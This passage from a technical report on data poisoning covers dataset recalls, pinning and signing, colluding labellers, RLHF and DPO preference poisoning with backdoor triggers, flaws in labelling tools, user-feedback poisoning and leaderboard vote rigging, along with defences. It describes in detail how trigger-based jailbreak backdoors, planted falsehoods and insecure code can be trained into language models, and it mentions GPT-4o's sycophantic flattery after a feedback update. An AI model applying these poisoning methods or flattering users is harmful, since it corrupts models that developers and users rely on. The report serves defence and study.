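Reading a random sample works well for small, heavily poisoned fine-tuning datasets but offers little protection for a pretraining corpus. In the blogger's collection, where 4.8% of the examples were bad, reading 60 would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad example. In an archive of 10 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, reading 1,000 would give a 2.5% chance. A buyer would have to read about 120,000 documents to raise that to 95%, and would still have to recognise the poison.

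A vendor can change how it cleans its data without announcing it, so later deliveries may differ from the first. Cesarano and Monperrus describe tools such as DVC and lakeFS, which give each version of a dataset a fixed reference. A buyer can use them to keep an unaltered copy of every delivery, compare it with the previous one and ask the seller about unexpected differences. This takes extra storage and staff time.

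When something goes wrong with a dataset, sellers can warn their customers because they know who they are, and a buyer can require this in the contract. Hubs are less able to do this because anyone can download most public datasets without giving a name.

### Recalling LAION-5B

People filter, translate and merge datasets, then publish the results under new names. These derived datasets can inherit a flaw from the original, but their files have different hashes, so a warning that identifies the original file by its hash won't match them.

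The recall of LAION-5B shows how hard it is to trace a flaw in a dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that LAION withdrew the dataset after the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it. Researchers who needed the official dataset had to wait eight months for the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B.

The withdrawal stopped LAION from distributing the list but did not affect copies people already had. Some had made smaller collections from it, such as LAION-Aesthetics, and others had trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Many developers then built further models on Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus say nobody could establish how many such models existed, and they blame a general gap in record-keeping. A model or dataset can descend from several others made by different organisations, and existing systems for certifying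 the origin of software can't represent that ancestry.

Anyone holding a list derived from LAION-5B could delete the web addresses that don't appear in Re-LAION-5B, along with the pictures downloaded from them. A model already trained on those pictures would have to be trained again.

A recall of poisoned data would probably be harder than LAION's, because LAION could compare its hashes with existing lists of illegal pictures and no comparable lists exist for poisoned data. If the makers didn't know which records an attacker had changed, they might have to withdraw the whole dataset for good.

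### What pinning prevents

The most direct defence against changes to a dataset on a hub is to pin it, which means naming an exact revision in the code that loads it. The table shows what a user receives after pinning in different situations.

| Situation | What a pinned download returns |
|---|---|
| A thief with a stolen token adds a poisoned revision | The earlier, unchanged files |
| A stranger takes over an abandoned name and uploads new files | An error |
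| The dataset was already poisoned when the user pinned it | The poisoned files |
| The publisher corrects a mistake | The old files, including the mistake |
| The hub withdraws the dataset | An error |
| The dataset is a list of web addresses, and one of the pictures changes | The old list, which leads to the new picture |
| An intruder alters files on the hub's own servers | Possibly altered files, unless the user's software recomputes the hashes |

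After a takeover, a request for a pinned revision fails because the stranger's repository doesn't contain it. According to Legit Security, this is why Hugging Face recommends pinning. The user has to give the revision's full identifier, because anyone with write permission can move a label such as "main" or "v2" to different files.

Pinning works best when somebody reviews the revision first, because otherwise it locks in data nobody has checked. A developer who pins a dataset also has to keep watching for corrections and recalls, and decide each time whether to move to the new revision. An organisation has to find every place where its code names a dataset. In their work on models, Saraf and Balassiano found vulnerable names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, where a quick search of the main program would miss them.

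### Mirrors, formats, signatures and tokens

Saraf and Balassiano advise organisations to scan important models and then copy them to storage they control. This practice, called mirroring, also suits datasets. It protects against deleted accounts, hijacked names and later tampering on the hub. However, mirroring large datasets takes a lot of storage, and a mirror can stay in use after the publisher withdraws the original. An organisation with its own mirror of LAION-5B could have kept training on it after the withdrawal without seeing any error. Each mirrored dataset therefore needs someone responsible for checking whether the publisher has withdrawn it. The mirror also needs protection, since loose permissions would give attackers another place to change the data.

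Declarative file formats, such as Parquet, CSV and JSON, contain data but no code to run. Accepting only these formats blocks the simplest attacks on the downloader, although publishers must first convert any dataset that depends on a script. The programs that read the files can still have faults. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in model-loading tools whose makers presented them as secure, and each allowed an attacker to run code. Some of these tools used JSON. Restricting file formats also does not stop poisoned content.

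If a publisher signs each revision with a key kept away from the hub, a thief with only a stolen token can upload files but can't sign them. Hugging Face lets publishers do this. The protection depends on users checking the signature and knowing which key to expect. Someone who takes over an abandoned name can sign with a new key, and that signature will be valid too. Users therefore need to get the publisher's key from somewhere other than the hub, such as the organisation's own website, and keep it.

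Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from a leak. Many of the tokens Lasso found would have been useless if they had expired within hours. Limiting a token to writing to one repository reduces the damage further, and a read-only token can't be used to poison anything. Short-lived tokens do mean that automated jobs need a way to obtain new ones, and the system that issues them becomes a target. Publishers can avoid many leaks by keeping tokens out of their code, as Lanyado advises.

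## How can labels be corrupted by the people and software that produce them?

Developers often buy labels from a vendor, which recruits workers and gives them labelling software. An attacker can work as a labeller (or pay one), break into the software, or breach the vendor.

### How a labelling job runs

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 photographs from security cameras sorted into "person" and "nothing". Someone first writes instructions for the workers who will label the photographs, with examples of difficult cases such as a person half hidden by a door. The writer of the instructions has more influence than any single worker, because one misleading rule changes the labels produced by everyone who follows it.

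The vendor loads the photographs into its labelling software and may pass some of the work to a subcontractor, whose staff the developer never meets. Each worker sees a photograph, the instructions and a set of buttons, and can often skip the photograph. A reviewer then checks some of the answers and can overwrite them. Finally, the vendor exports a file that pairs each photograph with a label. If the file contains only the final labels, the developer can't see who chose them or whether anyone disagreed.

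### Dishonest workers and rented accounts

Label flipping means deliberately giving an item the wrong label. A worker who flips labels at random mostly adds noise, but one who labels a photograph "nothing" whenever it shows a person carrying a red umbrella may plant a backdoor, with the umbrella as its trigger. The worker can't edit the photographs, so the trigger has to be something that already appears in them.

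Workers can also collude by agreeing in advance which labels to flip, and one person with several accounts can do the same. Some account holders pass a platform's identity check and then rent the account to somebody else, often for an ordinary reason, such as the renter living in a country the platform doesn't accept. The platform's records of identity, skill and past work then describe the wrong person.

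Hershkovitz cites research in which 25–35% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, were found to be suspicious or unreliable. He infers that if 3–5% of annotators coordinated, they could significantly change a model's behaviour. This is plausible, but careless survey respondents don't coordinate, so the research provides little evidence of how often anyone attempts such an attack.

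### Workers who ask a chatbot

Workers may also submit a chatbot's answers as their own to save time. This isn't poisoning, but the developer receives a chatbot's output instead of the human judgement it paid for.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early measurement of chatbot use among crowd workers. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. The classifier attributed 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries to a chatbot, depending on how much certainty they required. The task was tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

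Later estimates of chatbot use vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. They suspected chatbot use by fewer than 10% of respondents on Prolific, which recruits people for research, and by more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, but they had no independent proof of who had used one. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers.

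*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions they had made on Prolific. About 68% of the users had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

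The two Prolific figures are compatible, because Xu and Malkin counted people in a single survey, while Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions over three years. But the 1% figure may be too low, because the researchers had no records from the other AI services that three-quarters of the participants also used. The figure also comes from research studies, so the rate may differ in commercial labelling.

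Workers had little financial reason to stop using AI, because researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment. These included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly forbade AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed formats, which resemble labelling work. Prolific's chatbot detector doesn't check these formats, because it covers only open-ended answers.

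Researchers who pay crowd workers for written answers are often unsure what to do when those answers contain chatbot text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected such answers, including 38 who did so to train models. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot text, 25 excluded it and six kept it without special treatment. The most common clues were a chatbot-like style and unusually fast work, but neither is strong evidence that a particular worker used a chatbot.

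### Gold questions and agreement scores

A gold question is an item whose correct label the developer already knows. The software mixes gold questions with ordinary items and flags workers who get too many wrong. This catches people who click at random, but it's weaker against someone who flips only a few labels. A worker who flips 2% of labels at random has a 36% chance of answering 50 gold questions without a mistake (0.98^50). Dismissing everyone who makes one mistake would be too strict, because an honest worker who mislabels 5% of items would pass all 50 only 8% of the time.

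A worker who flips labels only on photographs with red umbrellas will pass unless a gold question contains one. Workers who collude can also compare questions to identify the gold ones that the software shows to many people. Developers therefore need to replace gold questions regularly and include rare cases, and experts have to label each new one.

Redundancy means asking several workers to label the same item and taking the majority answer. Their disagreements also help to identify poor workers. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who call almost every photograph "nothing" will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

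κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two workers each choose "nothing" for 80% of photographs, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is about 0.69.

These scores rest on the assumption that workers make mistakes independently. Workers who consult the same chatbot tend to repeat its mistakes, and their agreement looks like reliability. When colluders outvote an honest worker, a platform that scores people against the majority may trust the colluders more and dismiss the worker who gave the right label.

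### When colluders win the vote

Suppose 10% of a large pool of workers collude, and the software sends each item to three workers at random. The colluders decide the label if they hold two or three of the votes:

P(majority) = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If 10% of workers collude, each item gets three labels, and the majority label wins, the colluders control 2.8% of items, compared with 10% if each item had a single label. If honest workers are always right, only those 2.8% can be mislabeled. But if honest workers choose the wrong one of two labels 10% of the time, and colluders always choose the wrong one, the majority is wrong on about 9.5% of items, because a single colluder needs only one honest worker's mistake to form a majority.

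Random assignment also prevents colluders from choosing which items they control. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 photographs show a red umbrella, the colluders can expect to win the vote on about 28 of those.

This protection fails when workers choose their tasks. Hershkovitz warns that malicious workers can select items strategically and exploit voting systems that presume workers are reliable. With three labels per item, the job needs 300,000 labels, and a tenth of the workers supply about 30,000. If they put exactly two votes on each photograph they label, they control 15,000 photographs, or 15%. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of votes, assuming that the colluders still supply 10% of the labels.

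| Labels per item | Items controlled under random assignment | Most items controlled if workers choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16.7% |

Adding votes reduces the colluders' control under random assignment but increases it slightly when they can choose their items, because they no longer waste votes on items they would lose. Extra votes do increase the number of labels an attacker needs per item. Flipping 250 chosen photographs takes 250 labels from one account, 500 from two accounts or 750 from three. With three votes per item, the 500 labels needed are only 0.17% of all the labels in the job, so the share of dishonest workers is a poor measure of the danger.

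Workers can choose among tasks even without an open list, as long as they can skip items and the software keeps offering new ones.

### Poisoned preferences

Labelling work for chatbots often consists of comparing two replies and choosing the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is:

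P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' recorded choices more probable. In the policy stage that follows, the chatbot writes new replies and training rewards it for high scores. A worker who flips a preference therefore affects the chatbot only through the scores.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested both stages with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and a public set of harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic. They imagined a worker who wants a chatbot to comply with any harmful request that contains a secret trigger word. The worker writes harmful prompts, adds the trigger and marks the more harmful reply as the better one.

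Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 examples, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. When the trigger was present, it scored the safer reply higher in only 42.5% of test pairs, compared with about 73% without poisoning. Its accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in models of both sizes only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100 examples, were poisoned. But 3% was enough when the researchers ran the policy stage twice, or when they poisoned only prompts about murder, although the narrower backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. This may be partly because the attacker can't choose or directly label what the chatbot writes in the policy stage.

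Rando and Tramèr call poisoning 5% of the comparisons impractical in real scenarios, but that depends on how much work one account can do. At a minute per comparison, one person could produce the 2,100 needed for a dataset of 42,000 in about 35 hours. A dataset of a million comparisons would require 50,000.

The attack also assumes that the same worker writes the prompt and judges the replies, that nobody checks the labels, and that the developer reuses the prompts in the policy stage. Rando and Tramèr suggest having different workers write the prompts and judge the replies. If 10% of workers colluded and the software assigned both jobs at random, colluders would hold both for only 1% of examples. The developer would have to pay two people for each comparison, and a reviewer who can rewrite both parts could still carry out the attack.

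### Does the share or the number of flipped preferences matter?

In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Preference data may be different. Rando and Tramèr ran the policy stage twice on data with 3% poison, so the model saw more poisoned prompts than in one pass at 5%. The backdoor was still weaker, which they take as a sign that the share matters more. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly cites a theoretical result that an attacker who adds new comparisons must add them in proportion to the size of the dataset. If so, collecting more honest preferences would help protect against poisoning. But one result comes from a single dataset and the other from theory, so developers shouldn't yet rely on dataset size for protection.

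Choosing examples carefully can reduce the share an attacker needs to corrupt. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained a model on clean data, then took the comparisons where it most strongly favoured the chosen reply, flipped them and added a trigger to their prompts.

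| Poisoned comparisons | How the attacker picks them | Harmfulness with the trigger, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | At random | 2.26 |
| 0.5% | Using a model trained on clean data | 3.42 |
| 4% | At random | 3.43 |

GPT-4 gave these ratings to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters after five passes through the data. An ordinary worker sees too little of the dataset to make this selection, but a vendor's employee or an intruder who had copied the whole dataset could make it. The attacker would also need to know which model the developer planned to train, because the best examples for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the two other models tested. Flipping labels without a trigger was much less efficient. Even with careful selection, flipping 25% of the comparisons had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

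Theory helps explain why attackers benefit from choosing which labels to flip. Let z be the margin by which the model scores the worker's chosen reply above the other, and let σ(z) be the resulting probability of that choice. The slope of the training loss with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)) for the original label and σ(z) for the flipped one, so the difference is exactly 1 whatever z is. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* uses this to show that, in a simplified form of DPO, each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount in a direction the attacker can calculate beforehand. The attacker can then look for a small set of flips that add up to the desired change. Real language models don't meet the simplifying assumption, so for them the calculation is only approximate.

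An attacker, such as an intruder at a vendor, might also add whole comparisons to the dataset. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) made models produce favourable or unfavourable text about a chosen subject by adding poisoned comparisons equal to 1–5% of the original dataset.

Defences specific to preference data are still immature. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that existing defences gave limited protection in earlier experiments. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a form of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of flipped labels. A developer who uses it must decide how many flips to expect without knowing how many an attacker has made.

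### Flaws in labelling software

An intruder in the labelling software may be able to change the final labels without outvoting other annotators. Researchers have published security flaws in Label Studio and CVAT, two widely used open-source labelling tools. The records describe what an attacker could do, but report no actual attacks or altered labels.

The most serious flaws let an attacker impersonate someone else or gain extra privileges. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1502* describes a flaw in Label Studio that let a user plant a script that ran in other people's browsers and took over their accounts. Ecosyste.ms, an index of security advisories, lists an older flaw in which a secret key built into the program let outsiders forge proof that they had logged in. In CVAT, users with staff status could make themselves superusers, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-23526 CVAT vulnerable to privilege escalation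 of users with staff status*. An attacker who hijacks an account can presumably edit whatever its owner can, including labels, and the edits would appear under the owner's name.

Other flaws threatened the files around the labels. CVELogic's *CVE-2024-47172* (2024) reports that, until a fix in CVAT 2.19.1, anyone with an account could change any project's default storage location. An attacker might have used this to substitute images or divert finished labels. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper access control in Computer Vision Annotation Tool (CVAT)* (2025) describes a flaw that let a remote user create files without permission, and lists "data manipulation" as its most serious effect.

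Several flaws exposed data without giving an attacker a way to change it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-25295* (2025) describes a flaw in Label Studio's export functions that let an attacker read files on the server. A flaw in CVAT let users steal project backups that others had uploaded, but it didn't affect label uploads, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49135* (2025). Such theft could still help an attacker select preference examples efficiently. Another CVAT flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54573* (2025), let people open accounts with false email addresses, which would have made it easier for one person to cast several votes.

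Radical Notion's *humansignal label-studio Vulnerabilities* counts 11 published flaws in Label Studio since 2023. None is in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Their absence is weak evidence of safety, because changed labels are hard to notice.

Organisations that run their own labelling tools can fix known flaws by updating promptly, although an update may interrupt a job or break custom additions. They can also keep the server off the public internet, but remote workers then need another secure way to reach it.

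### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In 2026 it confirmed a breach that it traced to malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI services. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the stolen material appears to include workers' identity documents and recordings of their faces and voices. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, but Mercor hadn't confirmed that figure. The intruders may also have accessed datasets belonging to Mercor's clients.

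Meta paused its work with Mercor, and contractors filed five lawsuits over their personal data, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Both accounts describe theft, and neither mentions altered labels. Labels could still have been altered, because the malicious code collected passwords and other credentials, and some credentials let their holder change files as well as read them. A client with an export from before the intrusion could check for changes by comparing it with Mercor's current copy. To check work delivered only after the intrusion, the client would need to have some of it labelled again.

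The theft may also weaken the identity checks that labelling platforms depend on. Someone with a worker's passport scan and a recording of the worker's face has much of what a remote check requires, and the worker can't change their face the way they could change a leaked password.

LiteLLM was attacked again in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that LiteLLM's developers had accidentally published a file containing a key in May, then removed the file but never cancelled the key. An attacker used the key to release a version that stole credentials. Users downloaded that version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, and the attacker was trying stolen credentials within hours. Labelling vendors that use such tools need to be able to replace every credential quickly, which is difficult without a list of them.

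### Controls on workers, edits and exports

Identity checks make it harder for one person to open many accounts. Repeating them at unpredictable times also makes it harder to rent someone else's account, because the renter has to find the account holder each time. The checks collect the same kinds of documents and recordings that intruders took from Mercor, so a vendor should delete them as soon as it can. Identity checks also don't stop a verified worker from cheating.

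Assigning items at random and limiting both skipping and the amount of work per account remove most of the advantage colluders gain from choosing their items. The job may take longer because each item must wait for its assigned worker. Specialist work is harder to protect this way. If only six available doctors can read a type of scan, two colluders among them will often be assigned the same item.

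Per-project isolation means giving each project separate accounts, storage and credentials, so that a worker or intruder in one project can't reach the others. It limits the damage from a stolen password but requires more administration. It also fails if a flaw in shared software lets an intruder reach other projects, as the CVAT storage flaw would have.

A log of every edit, stored where project administrators can't change it, shows who set a label and who later overwrote it. It can also reveal collusion. Suppose the 100,000 photographs in the example, with three labels each, are divided equally among 100 workers. If photographs are assigned at random, any two workers should have about 61 in common. Two colluders who arranged to share another 250 would stand out. When workers choose their own tasks, innocent pairs may also share many photographs because they work the same hours, so a high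 count justifies checking the labels more closely but not accusing the workers. If an intruder has taken over an honest worker's account, the intruder's edits will appear in the log under that worker's name.

Blind re-labelling gives finished items to new workers who can't see the earlier answers. It can catch flips that gold questions miss, but a small random sample may not reveal a targeted attack. If 250 of the 100,000 labels are flipped and the developer re-labels 1,000, the sample will contain 2.5 flipped labels on average. If honest workers disagree on 5% of items, it will also contain around 50 ordinary disagreements. Re-labelling works better when the developer concentrates on rare subjects, suspicious pairs of workers or items where a reviewer overturned the vote. The new workers should come from a different vendor, which means showing the data to another company.

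A signed export lets the buyer detect changes made after the vendor signs it. The export is more useful if it also contains every worker's vote, under a pseudonym, and every reviewer's change. The buyer can then recalculate the majority labels and investigate any that don't match. Vendors may resist because the buyer could also see how much the workers disagree and how little review some items received.

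## What can enter through users' uploads and feedback?

A developer who trains on data from its own product accepts labels from anyone with an account, whereas a labelling vendor chooses its workers and can dismiss them. The product's users supply uploads, conversations and ratings. The developer trains a model on this data and returns it to the same users, who then produce the next batch.

An attacker's power depends on how much of the record they control. Someone who uploads a document controls all of its text. A spammer who sends email to their own account and reports it as "not spam" controls both the example and its label. A chatbot user writes the prompt and gives the rating, but the model generates the answer.

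### Tay and the Gmail reports

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that Microsoft suspended the account after more than 96,000 tweets.

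Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a weaker example of data poisoning than its reputation suggests. Users reportedly got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no learning. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) adds that other tweets were "organic", and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also describes Tay parroting users and then making offensive remarks of its own. Those remarks may have come from training on users' messages, or Tay may have been following the tone of the conversation. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not disclose what the vulnerability was. These accounts show that users could steer what Tay said, but not that they changed the underlying model.

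The attacks on Gmail's spam filter were more clearly aimed at training. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate, hoping to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate email. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say how far any of them shifted the boundary.

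Attackers also use feedback against legitimate content. In 2017 a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app in the Google and Apple stores. This kind of abuse can work through a ranking formula, even if no model is trained on the ratings. Bursztein warns developers not to assume that whoever benefits from false feedback is responsible for it, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to get them penalised.

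### Ratings in current products

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the ratings probably contributed, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that other changes in the same update may have contributed too. No attacker was involved, but the episode confirms that ordinary users' ratings have fed into the training of a very widely used model.

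Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI suggestions, trains on feedback much faster. Its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept or reject. The company calls this unusual, saying most other providers use static datasets or paid labellers. Its coding assistant, Composer, also learns from users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that each training cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions and that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours.

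Neither company's account describes a limit on how much one user can contribute or a filter for malicious feedback. The companies may have such controls and prefer not to publish them. Bursztein advises revealing as little as possible to people who probe a defence.

### Teaching a model a false fact with upvotes

A chatbot user can't write the model's answers, but can ask for one that contains a falsehood and then upvote it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having models choose at random between a true statement and a false one, such as a description of an invented African animal called a wag. The simulated attacker upvoted the false statement and downvoted the true one.

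The random choice matters because an attacker can upvote the falsehood only if the model sometimes produces it, and training has little left to change if the model always does. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials, so a recent commercial model will also follow such instructions. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rather than GPT-5, and checked the results on another model of similar size.

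The standard training set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The team trained the model with KTO, which learns from individual likes and dislikes instead of pairs of answers. They then tested the model without the instruction to choose at random. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's answer.

| Planted content | When choosing between two answers | When answering freely |
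|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% | 60% |

The 65% figure comes from prompts that also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. Without that question, the figure was 51%. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so in that version the model no longer favored the true answer but did not clearly favor the false one.

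The results for free answers matter more, because few people ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. Even 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000 had little effect on free answers about the animal and the news. With 5,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. It did so 93% of the time when the researchers wrote the training examples directly, as an insider could. Training on ratings can teach a model a false fact, but this is much harder for an attacker with only a user's access than for an insider.

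Insecure code was easier to plant. The 200 poisoned ratings led the model to write code that turned off a check on a website's identity in 60% of its free-form answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that reinforcing something a model already knows how to do is easier than overriding its knowledge.

### How close this comes to a real product

Hillel and colleagues assembled the ratings with a script and did not attack a live service. Commercial developers may filter feedback in ways the experiment didn't reproduce and may combine it with many other training signals.

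A product could also dilute poisoned ratings more than the false-news test did. In that test, 100 poisoned ratings had a measurable effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when they were mixed with 10,000 clean ones. This suggests that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning. It conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's evidence that the share matters in preference data. But if a product collected a million ratings per training round, 200 poisoned ones would make up 0.02%, about a fiftieth of the lowest share in the false-news test.

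The training method may also matter. When the researchers switched to DPO, which uses pairs of answers, they reported an effect of 11% on the two-choice questions about the animal and 5% on free answers. They describe this as comparable to the effect with KTO, but it is much weaker.

The attack leaves a visible trace, because the false statement appears in the user's prompt. A developer could exclude any rated answer that copies a sentence from the prompt, but this would also discard honest conversations in which users ask for proofreading or quotation. It would also miss the insecure code, where the prompt only names a setting. Hillel and colleagues tried several wordings of the random choice, and all of them worked, so blocking one phrase would achieve little.

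### Rigged votes on public leaderboards

Ratings also enter training sets through public sites that compare models. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user submits a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes and has released some of the votes as datasets. One release contains 57,477 votes, according to *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), and another has about 136,000 from April to July 2025. Voters in the larger release are anonymous, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) notes that they can be grouped only by the language of the prompt. Someone who downloads the data would therefore struggle to tell whether a few people cast many of the votes.

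Developers have a reason to train on this material. In experiments for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), adding a moderate amount of Arena data to a model's fine-tuning data raised its score on ArenaHard, a related test, by an estimated 112% but helped little on other tasks.

The site hides the models' names to prevent biased voting, but simple software can often recognise a model from its choice of words. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers identified most target models with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts because the target rarely appeared.

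*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target model's ranking. According to the abstract, hundreds of rigged votes can improve a ranking, but the main simulations used 20,000 to raise models by about ten places. Both teams worked with copies of past votes. Chatbot Arena said at the time of the first study that it knew of no real attempt to rig its rankings.

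If all 3,127 votes entered the larger release, they would make up about 2.3% of it, more than the 0.5% that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model but less than the roughly 5% that corrupted their finished chatbot. Arena users also write the prompt and judge the answers, as that attack requires. But votes that always favour one company's model would probably teach a preference for that model's style rather than a backdoor. Neither vote-rigging study trained a model on the manipulated votes.

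### How a cap changes the number of accounts

A per-account cap limits how many ratings, votes or prompts one user can contribute. If an attack needs N actions and each account may perform m, the number of accounts is:

accounts needed = N ÷ m, rounded up

The table applies this to the 200 poisoned ratings in the false-fact experiment and to the attempt to move a model from fifth place to first, assuming the cap covers the whole collection period.

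| Cap per account | Accounts for 200 ratings | Accounts if the site caps votes (3,127 needed) | Accounts if the site caps prompts (206,000 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 32 | 2,060 |
| 20 | 10 | 157 | 10,300 |
| 5 | 40 | 626 | 41,200 |

Capping prompts protects a comparison site much more than capping votes does. For a chatbot, even a strict cap may be too weak on its own, because if accounts cost $1 each, the 40 accounts needed under a cap of five would cost only $40. The developer also has to make accounts harder to obtain, for example by requiring a phone number. That may put off honest users, and people may vote differently once they have to log in.

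If the developer trains on a random tenth of the ratings it collects, the attacker has to submit about 2,000 to get 200 into the training set. With a cap of five ratings per account, that takes 400 accounts. A cap that resets every day is much weaker. An attacker who spread the 206,000 prompts over 30 days would need only 69 accounts at 100 prompts a day.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* suggests basing the cap on normal use, such as the median user's number of prompts. Up to half of users exceed the median, so a cap at the median would discard some of the most active users' data.

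### Weighting accounts and votes

A developer can reduce the weight of each further report from the same account instead of imposing a fixed limit. For example, if the first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2 and the third as 1/3, then 1,000 reports from one account add up to about 7.5. Bursztein recommends decaying weights of this general kind, but they don't help if an attacker spreads the reports over many accounts.

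Giving less weight to feedback from new accounts makes those accounts less useful to attackers. A reputation score can also give more weight to accounts whose past reports proved accurate. Both measures favour established users, so the product learns more slowly from newcomers. But attackers can wait for accounts to mature or buy old ones. Bursztein says that widespread limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped create a black market in both.

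Comparing a user's votes with normal voting can catch an attacker who votes at random whenever the target model is absent, but an attacker who follows the public ranking instead votes much more like a normal user. The site could publish a slightly inaccurate ranking to expose people who copy it, but that would also mislead honest readers. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a confident prediction of the winner. Their strictest setting reduced the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. This filter also removes honest votes for a model that people have underrated.

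### Delay, trusted tests and rollback

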